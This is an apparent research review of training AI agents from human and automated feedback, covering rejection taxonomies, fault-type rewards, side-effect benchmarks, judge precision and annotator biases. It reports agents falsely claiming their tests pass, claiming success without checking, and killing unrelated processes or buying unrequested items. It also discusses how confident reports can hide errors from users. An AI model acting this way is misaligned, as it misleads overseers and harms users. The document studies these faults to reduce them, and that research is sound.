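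Borovkov and colleagues sorted the rejections into seven groups according to what the copilot suggested and what the operator did instead. Annotators read 100 random examples from each group, wrote a note explaining each rejection, and gave it a category. The researchers merged these categories into one taxonomy and scaled up the results to estimate each category's share of all rejections.

| Reason for rejection | Estimated share | Typical cases |
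|---|---|---|
| Model error | 43.2% | Opening the wrong procedure, closing the chat too early, ignoring the customer's latest question |
| Acceptable suggestion | 37.2% | The operator softens the wording or makes an optional check first |
| Limits of the environment | 6.9% | The customer sends an image that the text-only model can't read |
| Other | 12.7% | Various rare patterns |

At least 44.1 percent of the rejections were therefore not the model's fault, because the suggestion was acceptable or the model lacked the necessary access. The true figure may be considerably higher, because Borovkov and colleagues list some problems caused by the software under model error. They estimate that up to 26 percent of all rejections may result from the way the software assembles and shortens the model's input, which can drop a message the model needed.

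Sampling adds an uncertainty of at most about four percentage points to each share. A more serious problem is that the annotators had to infer the operators' reasons. If an operator rejected a step because of a service outage they had heard about elsewhere, the chat would not show it. Borovkov and colleagues also don't report how often two annotators agreed on a reason.

The 700 notes cover about one rejection in 13, which is enough to estimate the shares but not to identify which of the other 8,670 suggestions were acceptable. The notes were therefore useful for diagnosis rather than training. Borovkov and colleagues trained the copilot on the unexplained rejections using Direct Preference Optimization, which here makes the operator's action more likely relative to the rejected suggestion. The copilot's accuracy fell from 76.0 to 70.0 percent, and a similar method lowered it to 68.7 percent.

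The researchers attribute this loss partly to the acceptable suggestions, because each one taught the copilot that a good action was bad. The training pairs also contained too many difficult cases and favored certain kinds of action. Nobody repeated the training without the acceptable suggestions, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from missing reasons.

The operators' corrections were more useful than their rejections. Borovkov and colleagues added examples of what operators did after rejecting a suggestion and trained the copilot to imitate them. Accuracy on rejected cases rose from 14.9 to 25.7 percent, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. Imitation works even if the rejected suggestion was acceptable, because the operator's action was presumably acceptable too.

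Borovkov and colleagues recommend that operators choose from standard reasons, such as "acceptable with minor edits" or "missing verification". Neither these reasons nor the taxonomy would identify side effects. A suggestion to change the wrong account and an inappropriate greeting would both count as model errors. The company already uses a more suitable checklist to grade whole conversations. The checklist includes entering incorrect data and performing an action the customer didn't request, and it grades some errors by whether they had critical consequences.

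### Rewarding an agent for avoiding a named fault

*MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used written explanations in training, but language models, not people, wrote all of them. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that solves tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. It attempted each of 2,017 tasks twice while a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed every step, flagged the bad ones and explained each problem in one sentence. The larger model then supplied a corrected step so that the run could continue and reveal later mistakes. This process identified 12,746 wrong steps.

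A third model, Claude Opus 5, turned the explanations into error types. It read batches of wrong steps, proposed a name and definition for each recurring fault, and then labeled every wrong step from the finished list. Its instructions said that learning to avoid a fault in half of the examples should help with the other half, and that the fault should be common enough to be worth fixing. Repeating a failed command unchanged qualifies, but misusing one option of one encryption tool is too rare. Tian and colleagues kept the eight types that each covered at least 1 percent of the wrong steps.

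| Error type | Share of wrong steps | Share of tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | 15.4% | 46.7% |
| Repeats unnecessary checks | 11.5% | 42.2% |
| Retries without fixing the cause | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Fails to produce runnable commands | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Kills processes without checking their identities | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Treats guesses as facts | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Claims success without verification | 1.7% | 8.9% |
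| Prints a binary file as text | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| All eight (a step can have several) | 52.1% | 75.4% |

Training starts just before a known mistake. The program recreates that situation by rerunning the earlier commands in a fresh copy of the task, and discards the starting point if any output differs. Of 640 starting points, 219 passed this check. The agent then continues from there, and its reward is

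reward = 1 if the final tests pass and the named fault is absent; otherwise 0

Gemini 3.8 Flash checks for the fault by reading the agent's next five steps alongside the fault's name, definition and examples.

Suppose 16 runs start at a point where the agent once claimed success without testing its work. Eight runs pass the final tests, but in three of those the agent makes the same false claim and passes by luck. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. If only the tests count, the average is 0.5 and all eight passing runs get +0.5. With the fault check added, only the other five earn a reward, so the average falls to 0.31 and the three lucky runs get −0.31.

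This rule gives zero reward to any run that commits the fault or fails its tests. The reward therefore doesn't reflect how much the fault matters, and the agent gets no credit for caution alone. In the tea robot's objective, by contrast, a and b let the developer weigh delay against damage.

Tian and colleagues measured how often the agent repeated four of the eight faults, using 20 new starting points for each. On average, the faults recurred 43 to 57 percent less often after training, depending on which of two models judged the steps. False claims about tests fell from 26.7 to 8.1 percent when Gemini judged the steps, and from 29.8 to 11.7 percent when Qwen3.8-27B did. Gemini also supplied the training reward, so Qwen's similar result makes it less likely that the agent had only learned to get good ratings from Gemini.

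Training on test results alone did not remove these faults. TMax-4B, which other researchers trained this way from the same base model, still made false claims in 22.5 percent of cases, according to Gemini. Its rate of printing binary files as text was 21.9 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the base model.

Tian and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to see which ones helped. The table shows scores on two benchmarks of terminal tasks.

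| Training method | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 189 random tasks, test results only | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| 189 tasks where the faults occurred | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| The same tasks, starting just before a fault | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same starts, with the fault check added to the reward | 51.8% | 21.3% |

The fault check added 6.5 points on one benchmark and 3.3 on the other, even though both benchmarks score only task success. Tian and colleagues trained each version once, so part of the difference may be chance. They also didn't measure fault rates for the intermediate versions, so the 43 to 57 percent fall in fault rates reflects the whole method. Some of that fall may come from practicing at the points where the agent used to go wrong.

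### Side effects too rare to become a type

The eight types leave out 47.9 percent of the wrong steps, or about 6,100. Many of these are one-off technical mistakes, such as reading the numbers in an audio file in the wrong byte order. A rare but serious side effect would also be left out, because a fault must appear in about 127 wrong steps to become a type. If the agent deleted a user's files in one of every thousand wrong steps, there would be only about 13 cases, too few to form a type however much damage they did.

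Lowering the threshold would help only a little. About a third of the starting points passed the rerun check, so 13 cases would leave about four to train on. A developer could keep a type if it is common or severe, but someone would have to grade the severity and probably stage more examples.

Other side effects wouldn't appear among the wrong steps, because the reviewer is instructed to flag a step only if it makes failure at the task more likely. If the agent deletes an unrelated folder and the tests still pass, the reviewer has no reason to flag the deletion. The 52.1 percent is therefore a share of the faults that threaten the task, and the total number of side effects the agent caused is unknown.

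The type of wrong step closest to a side effect is killing processes without checking what they are. In one example, an unknown process is blocking the network port that a web service uses. The agent plans to move the service to another port, but its command instead shuts down a database and every Python program. The reviewer points out that the port is still blocked and that the database is down unnecessarily, so its explanation covers both a task fault and a side effect. This type accounts for about 600 wrong steps, but Tian and colleagues didn't measure whether training made it rarer, because they measured only types with enough starting points left after the rerun check. Process numbers usually change between runs, which may have ruled out many of these cases.

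### How much a written reason adds

A model that writes its own explanations can only describe faults it recognizes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much feedback adds to what a model can find on its own. They had a model insert errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions and write feedback at three levels of detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers. The table shows how often they fixed the inserted error.

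| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

When feedback named the problem, the larger model fixed about three more errors per hundred than when it received only a verdict, and the smaller model fixed about six more. The two middle rows come from only about 400 answers per model, so part of these gains could be due to chance. Explaining how to fix the error helped the smaller model much more. The feedback was unusually accurate because the model that wrote it had inserted the error.

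Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used 1,000 examples of negative feedback from real conversations. Gemini resolved 89 percent of the problems with the feedback and 70 percent without it, while Qwen resolved 53 percent with it and 26 percent without it. Gemini succeeded only with the feedback in 215 cases, so users gave it information it hadn't found for itself about a fifth of the time. For Qwen, the figure was 27 percent. These numbers are less reliable than those for the inserted errors because the automated check agreed only weakly with a human annotator (chance-corrected agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

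The researchers had also removed about half of the original feedback because it wouldn't apply to other users, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. This filtering makes sense for a general chatbot, but for a household robot it could discard details the robot can't infer, such as which vase belonged to the owner's grandmother.

Results were less encouraging in an earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers using users' complaints, then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. Compared with training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, this raised scores on a set of short questions in three of four tests, but lowered scores on longer and more complex questions in all four.

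Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automated judges undervalue feedback. In real conversations where a revision made with feedback fixed the problem and one made without it did not, a judge model comparing the two chose the correct one in 34 percent of Gemini's cases and 54 percent of Qwen's. This might explain part of the earlier result, but the study tested revisions rather than training. Liu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when a request is already clear.

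Models also don't always act on a good explanation. For *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback from another model that could see the correct answer. Explanations worked much better than only telling the model that its answer was wrong. For Llama 4 Maverick, they raised final accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on a mathematics competition and 10.6 points on a set of science questions. But no model reached the accuracy it would have had if it had used all the feedback. In tests of two versions of Claude 3.7 on four sets of questions, 63 to 100 percent of the problems still unsolved after ten attempts were failures to follow clear, accurate feedback. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

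A developer who trains on revisions has to check that each one fixed the fault. With Qwen3-8B, about 47 percent of the revisions in real conversations still contained the problem the user had pointed out. The written reason can help with this check. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an automated checker the explanation of how to fix an inserted error, it agreed well with human annotators about whether a revision had fixed the error. Without the explanation, a judge picked the only corrected answer just 54.6 percent of the time for Gemini's revisions.

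## Labeling side effects apart from task success in computer-use agents

The reviewer of Tian and colleagues' command-line agent flagged only steps that endangered the task. AgentRewardBench, a data set that Xing Han Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, labels side effects whether or not the agent completed its task. It contains 1,302 runs by web agents, AI systems that browse sites and fill in forms for a user. For each run, human experts judged separately whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. An agent that orders the printer its user wanted, along with two cartridges nobody asked for, would be marked as both succeeding and causing side effects.

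Lù and colleagues used these answers to test automatic judges, language models that read the record of a run and answer the same questions. Developers need reliable judges because training an agent produces far more runs than people can read. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was right 61 to 65 percent of the time when it labeled a run a success, but about 7 percent of the time when it labeled a run as having a side effect.

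The experts agreed with each other on success in 89.3 percent of cases. There seems to be no such figure for side effects, and a plain agreement percentage wouldn't mean much, because two annotators who each ticked "side effect" on a random 5 percent of runs would still agree 90.5 percent of the time.

Even the success labels are open to dispute. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an expert recheck 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one rejected run, the agent was asked to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

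### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

The 7 percent is GPT-4o mini's precision, the share of flagged runs that really have a side effect. Recall is the share of runs with a side effect that the judge flags. Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. If p is the share of runs with a side effect, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless runs that the judge flags by mistake, then

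precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of side effects and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless runs.

| Share of runs with the fault | True alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 27% | 216 | 73 | 75% |
| 7% | 56 | 93 | 38% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The judge is equally good in every row. To reach 50 percent precision when 2 percent of runs have the fault, it would have to cut its false alarms from 10 percent of harmless runs to about 1.6 percent.

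A judge that flagged runs at random would have a precision equal to the share of runs that had side effects. So unless GPT-4o mini did worse than chance, at most about 7 percent of the AgentRewardBench runs, or some 90, had side effects. The experts counted 356 runs, or 27 percent, as successes, so the model's precision on success was more than twice the chance level. Its precision on side effects could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good for such a rare fault.

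In ordinary use, side effects may be rarer still. Rosset and colleagues ran their own automatic verifier on two agents across three sets of web tasks and found between 0.002 and 0.020 side-effect faults per run. On the set with the most side effects, GPT-5 made less than half as many false or invented claims as Fara-7B, a much smaller model. But GPT-5 caused about 12 side effects in some 600 runs, compared with about 6 for Fara-7B. Those counts are too small to show which agent causes more of them, but they suggest that an agent can get much better at its tasks without causing fewer side effects.

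Low precision does less harm in training if the false alarms are random, but they probably aren't. If the reward subtracts 1 for every flag, the judge in the table lowers the reward by an average of 0.8 for a harmful run and 0.1 for a harmless one, a difference of 0.7 however rare side effects are. But suppose the judge instead tends to flag runs in which the agent opens the shopping cart to check a delivery charge. With 98 false alarms for every 16 true ones, the agent may mainly learn to stop checking delivery charges.

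An imprecise judge can also save people work. At a base rate of 2 percent, someone who reads only the 114 flagged runs out of 1,000 will find 16 of the 20 side effects. Without the judge, they would have to read about 800 runs in random order to find that many.

### Noticing a fault and giving it the wrong name

Side effects are rare, so Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) constructed them in *AgentHorizon*. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions for desktop computers and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so that each instruction was matched with competent work on a slightly different request. In one item, the annotator publishes a changelog even though this wasn't part of the paired instruction.

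The benchmark has 523 correct runs and 850 faulty ones, and all but six of the faulty runs have one of three failure types. The table shows how often three judges both rejected a run and chose the right type.

| Failure type | When it applies | Runs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Mistake | The run misses the main goal | 273 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 57.5% |
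| Bad Side Effect | The run reaches the goal, but an unrequested action creates cost, risk, exposure or cleanup | 232 | 24.1% | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Misunderstanding | The run misreads a detail, without harm to anything else | 339 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 87.3% |

None of the other seven judges in this comparison exceeded 9 percent on side effects. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

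GPT-5.5 scores low on side effects largely because it labels them as the wrong type. In the harder part of the benchmark, it rejected 90 percent of the 301 faulty runs and accepted about 30. Even if all 30 had side effects, it rejected at least 77 of the 107 side-effect runs there, or 72 percent. So it usually rejected side-effect runs but gave another reason. Because of this leakage, a developer who trained a side-effect penalty on GPT-5.5's labels would lose most of the examples. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted about a quarter of the faulty runs in the same part, so it may have failed to flag many side-effect runs at all.

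The types can be hard to tell apart. In one run, the agent posts an update to a Slack channel that reaches the whole organization, which the instruction didn't ask for. That could be a misread detail, and it counts as a side effect only because it affects other people. GPT-5.5 rejected this run, and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled it a success. Lù and colleagues didn't measure agreement between independent annotators, so nobody knows how consistently people would tell the types apart. Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

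A judge also can't recognize a side effect without knowing the request. When the researchers withheld the instructions, one model labeled about 99 percent of the runs successful, whether or not they had been swapped.

Each faulty run gets only one type, and Bad Side Effect applies only to runs that reached their goal. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and also fails its task, the run is labeled Critical Mistake, and the label doesn't record the deletion. The separate questions in AgentRewardBench avoid this problem because they let experts report side effects in failed runs too.

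Reviewing the failure types took 15 minutes per recording, out of 7.15 hours to record and check each one. Ordinary runs would probably take longer to review, because the annotators had designed each pair so that confusing the two instructions would cause a particular kind of failure, and the reviewers could compare the instructions to see what to look for. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar run would first have to find the side effect, and the median run here had 121 steps. An automatic judge can include the type as one more field in the same answer. GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per run in total, including the verdict and a short explanation.

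### A separate search for side effects

Many automatic judges grade a run against a rubric, a list of things the task requires. One agent, asked to "compare the delivery times for this car part on two sites", put the part in the shopping cart. A rubric for that task will cover both sites and both delivery times, but it won't include a rule against adding the part to the cart.

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft and Browserbase, looks for side effects in a separate step. A language model first writes a rubric from the task alone. The verifier then scores the agent's run against the rubric, using the screenshots most relevant to each item. In a further pass, it looks for unrequested actions with lasting effects that the rubric hasn't already penalized, and adds them to the rubric.

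The verifier produces two scores. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a side effect such as an unwanted warranty almost always makes it a no. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

A side effect takes away part of this score, and a more serious one takes away more. Suppose, with invented point values, that an agent earns all 10 points for the task but leaves an unwanted item in the cart. If the rubric item added for this is worth 2 points and the agent earns none of them, the score is 10/12, or 0.83. If the agent buys the unwanted item and the added rubric item is worth 5 points, the score is 10/15, or 0.67. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success, so the first agent passes on process and the second fails. The size of the deduction works like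 a severity tag, although a language model chooses it.

The verifier's chance-corrected agreement with people about the outcome was 0.64 on the first set of labeled runs and 0.58 on the second. On the second set, agreement between two people was 0.53 to 0.57. The verifier passed only 1 percent and 8 percent of the runs that people failed, but it also failed nearly a third of the runs they passed.

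Rosset and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the side-effect pass, and it is almost impossible to judge from these results. The two sets contain 246 runs, all by Fara-7B. At the rates the verifier found for that agent on the same kinds of task, they would include about two side effects. A verifier that missed both would have nearly the same agreement scores. The rates come from the verifier's own counts, so they exclude any side effects it missed.

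After reading the verifier's explanations, annotators in the second set changed 16.6 percent of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator said they had given too much credit to work that looked mostly correct. Some annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier, but the result suggests that human labels miss faults in long runs, and side effects are probably among the easiest to miss.

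### One order under three labeling schemes

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, combines task success and side effects in a single label. Annotators labeled 272 desktop runs as successes or failures. A run succeeded only if the computer ended up in the state the user had asked for and the agent had made no unrequested changes that someone would need to fix. Harmless extra clicks didn't make a run a failure. There were 139 successes and 133 failures, with no record of how many failures were due to side effects.

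Such a benchmark can't show whether a judge notices side effects. If 7 of the 133 failures were side effects in otherwise successful runs, a judge could wrongly pass all seven, get everything else right and still have a precision of 95 percent. The best single judge that Lin and colleagues tested reached 82.9 percent. Requiring three judge setups to agree raised this to 89.8 percent but left about a third of the runs without a verdict.

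Other benchmarks can miss side effects entirely. AppWorld and WorkArena test agents on everyday apps and office software, and check the results with a program. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) took correct runs and added one unrequested change to each. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The checker passed a run that sent one coworker the same request twice.

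AppWorld's checker passed confirmed duplicates in 6 of the 48 tasks. When WorkArena's checker ran only after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. Neither checker passed any run in which Abrich confirmed that the requested work was missing or wrong. He designed the changes after reading the checkers' code, so these counts don't show how often the checkers would miss such errors by real agents. Once he knew about the AppWorld gap, it was easy to close with a rule that counted the new records, which rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

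To compare the three schemes, suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phone charger. Four attempts go differently, and the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, as in Tian and colleagues' system. With separate labels, the developer can use a reward like the tea robot's objective:

reward = T − D·H

where T is 1 for the right charger and 0 otherwise, H is 1 if the agent also bought an unwanted warranty, and D is the cost of that harm, here 0.5. The reward in *TAP* (2026), a method for training agents to carry out tasks safely, has these two terms along with small charges for such things as each tool call.

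| Run | Task success only | One merged label | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right charger | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Right charger and unwanted warranty | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wrong charger | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong charger and unwanted warranty | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

If only task success counts, the agent isn't penalized for adding the warranty. The merged label penalizes the warranty but treats the last three runs as equally bad, so an agent that chooses the wrong charger and adds the warranty gains nothing by correcting only one of those mistakes. Separate labels reward it for correcting either one.

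A developer who has separate labels for task success and side effects can always merge them by marking every run with a side effect as a failure. But the developer can't recover the separate labels from the merged one, so the merged data can't provide a side-effect penalty for another agent to reuse.

Even with separate labels, the developer has to choose D. If doing nothing earns a reward of 0 and D is above 1, an agent scores higher by giving up than by buying the right charger along with a warranty. *TAP* also subtracts an idle penalty, c₀, when an agent achieves nothing and causes no harm. Ignoring the smaller penalties, this raises the threshold above which giving up scores higher to D = 1 + c₀. The user would probably want D to be well below that threshold for a five-dollar warranty and well above it for a deleted database.

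### What developers have trained on

AgentRewardBench, *AgentHorizon* and *CUARewardBench* use their human side-effect labels to evaluate judges. Lù and colleagues suggest using their instruction pairs as training examples but didn't train on them. Lin and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test their method in real reinforcement learning, and Rosset and colleagues don't report training an agent with their verifier.

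Some developers train on the verdicts of automatic judges, but often the only verdict is whether the task succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a judge's yes-or-no answer as the reward and corrects for the judge's error rate. This correction can't account for side effects that the judge's question didn't cover. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that inspects files and applications and writes a report with several dimensions, which helps decide which runs to train on. Its checks start from the task's declared requirements, and users rarely list side effects to avoid, such as buying a warranty.

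Programmed checks have the same gap. According to Abrich, three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests on a set of tasks that includes the dinner payments. All three would give the duplicate request full reward. These rewards wouldn't train an agent to send requests twice, but they also wouldn't correct an agent that already did.

When researchers have trained computer agents with a separate harm signal, programs have produced that signal. In *TAP*'s own benchmark, harm is the fraction of items that the agent corrupts. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) used fixed rules to recognize forbidden actions, such as a command that deletes a whole directory. The program attaches the penalty to the offending action, so the agent doesn't have to work out which step caused it. The program also scales penalties separately from the task reward to keep either from overwhelming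 the other.

On a benchmark of terminal tasks, agents trained this way committed an average of 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on task success alone. They completed 9.7 percent of tasks and the other agents completed 12.2 percent, a difference within the variation between training runs. The small model that Li and Shi used could rarely solve these tasks, so this test doesn't show whether the penalty would lower a capable agent's task success. On simpler tasks they designed, violations fell to nearly zero and task success stayed high. Agents trained on penalties alone stopped completing tasks in every training run.

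A rule is easy to apply and gives few false alarms, which helps a lot when the fault is rare. But like Sparrow's rules, it covers only what someone thought to forbid. In one of Abrich's tests, an agent added the right songs to a queue and then started playing music without being asked. A rule against deleting directories would not have caught this, and both the original checker and his repaired version passed the run.

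## When people give the wrong reason

A programmed rule like Li and Shi's applies the same test to every action, but a person has to notice what bothered them and then report it correctly, and can fail at either step. When that happens, the training data contain a false label that looks just like a true one. Some of the experiments described earlier couldn't detect this problem because the researchers gave participants their reasons, as in Peng and colleagues' mushroom task.

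### Error tags that follow the tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well people tag specific errors in AI-written text. Crowdworkers read 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. For each text, they answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors such as false statements, irrelevance, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave the same texts only an overall score from 1 to 5.

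Some of the texts were decoys that the same model had written for a different request. A decoy should fail on relevance, but it should not contain more false statements than any other text. The instructions told annotators to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality. Annotators still marked the decoys as less factual and more self-contradictory. The decoys' irrelevance did not affect the labels for repetition, refusal or formatting in this way. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly formed an overall impression, which then influenced each tag.

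In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, hid this instruction from the annotators, and collected tags on 1,500 texts. They also checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals. The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate.

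| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Even if every tag was correct, the crowdworkers found only about one in eleven of the factual errors in assertive texts, despite instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also missed misrepresentations of the request more often when the text was assertive.

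The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style and found errors in roughly 6, 12 and 14 of them. Those numbers are too small to show that assertive texts really contain more errors, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But crowdworkers reported errors in assertive texts less than a third as often as in cautious ones, and the researchers found no sign that the assertive texts were more accurate.

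An agent that ends a run with a confident report might benefit in the same way. If it says it has tidied the folder and everything is in order, its user may be less likely to look for deleted files. However, Hosking and colleagues didn't test agents, and a false statement in a summary is a task fault rather than a side effect.

Annotators in their study earned 60 pence for checking a pair of texts for errors and 30 pence for giving a pair overall scores, so tagging probably took about twice as long as scoring. Annotators who had just checked for errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. A developer who adds tags to an existing approval button therefore can't assume that the approvals will stay the same.

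### An overall impression that colors the details

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described this kind of leakage as the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person influences ratings of their separate traits. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Across eight judges, the average correlation between general ability as an officer and skill at flying was 0.67.

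Such correlations don't prove that one rating influenced another, because people with one good quality may really have others. To test for influence, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students an interview with a Belgian college instructor, who was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students also rated his accent and mannerisms worse in the cold version. When 34 other students watched the interviews without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so what he said must have changed the ratings.

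Students who saw the cold instructor said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They denied that their dislike had affected how they rated those traits. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the students had cause and effect backwards. If these students had been marking features for a reward model, they would have marked his accent as the reason for their dislike, when the real cause was his coldness.

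People have less room to interpret whether a vase is broken than whether an accent is irritating. The halo effect would probably distort severity tags more than damage tags, since an owner annoyed at waiting ten minutes for tea could easily call a small chip "severe". It would distort vague categories such as "careless" more than either.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can also explain a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs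 as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with annotators of AI outputs. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the page asking them to justify their choice presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Wu then classified the 200 justifications by what they described.

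| What the justification described | Share |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer the person had rejected | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Participants failed to report 91 percent of the swaps, but only a fifth of the justifications clearly described the wrong answer. About a third still matched the original choice, and many of the others were remarks such as "Good response. I like it", which contain no reason a developer could use. Language models did the initial sorting of the justifications, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

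The trick also depends on hiding one of the two answers, which a developer can avoid by asking for the reason on the same screen as the verdict. But Wu found that justifications for unnoticed swaps had about the same length and timing as genuine ones, so a developer can't easily filter out invented reasons.

Neither experiment shows that people's reasons are wrong when nobody has tampered with their choices. Wu cites an older study by Nisbett and Wilson that comes closer. Participants chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason, and they instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

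### Different reasons for the same verdict

Two people can also give different reasons without either being wrong. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) compared 744 annotators in six groups, divided by age (younger or older) and by whether they identified as Black, Latino or White. The annotators judged whether sentences were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and highlighted the words that supported their choice.

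The researchers compared the highlights only where all six groups had chosen the same label. This happened for 44 and 58 percent of the items in the two sentiment data sets and 32 percent of the common-sense questions. Even on these items, the highlights differed between groups. In the sentiment tasks, younger Black annotators' highlights matched the other groups' least well. On a question about where people stand in a line outside, annotators could agree on "bus depot" while one highlighted "people standing" and another "a line outside".

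Only one person from each group judged each item, so the study doesn't show how much members of the same group disagree. None of the tasks involved side effects either. But the result makes it risky to collect feature marks from a single group. If one person disapproves of a robot because it carried hot tea past a child and another because it moved too fast, both reasons may belong in the penalty, but a program that keeps only the most common mark would discard one.

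### How a few wrong tags fill a rare category

Even if people rarely give the wrong reason, many of the side-effect tags can be false. Suppose the tea robot's owner disapproves of 200 runs, 160 because they were slow and 40 because of a side effect, and gives the wrong tag a tenth of the time in both cases. Then 16 of the slow runs and 36 of the runs with a side effect get a side-effect tag, so 16 of the 52 side-effect tags, or about 31 percent, are false. Only 4 of the 148 "too slow" tags are false.

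At the same error rate, the false share rises quickly as side effects become rarer, as it did for the automatic judges of computer-use agents:

| Side effects among 200 disapprovals | True side-effect tags | False side-effect tags | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 36 | 16 | 31% |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 68% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 84% |

When side effects are as rare as tagging errors, half the side-effect tags are false. The owner has one advantage over those judges, because the owner tags only disapproved runs, where side effects are more common.

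Random errors of this kind don't stop a model from learning. However common each reason is, 90 percent of disapprovals for damage get a side-effect tag, compared with 10 percent of disapprovals for slowness, so a model with enough data can still tell the two apart.

Errors that follow a pattern do more harm. Suppose the owner presses "broke something" out of irritation, and all 16 false tags come from the 40 slowest runs. Then 40 percent of the disapprovals of those runs carry a side-effect tag, compared with none for the other 120 slow runs. The penalty model learns to treat very long runs as harmful in themselves, and more tags from the same owner reinforce the error. A painting robot given this penalty would have an incentive to rush.

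### Ways to reduce leakage

Annotators can judge each fault in a separate pass. *Procedures in employment psychology* already advised judges to rate everyone on one ability before moving on to the next. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a stricter version, used in a contest for programs that turn data into text. The organizers collected ratings of quality and naturalness in separate tasks. They hid the source data from the people who rated naturalness, so those raters couldn't mark a sentence down for getting the data wrong.

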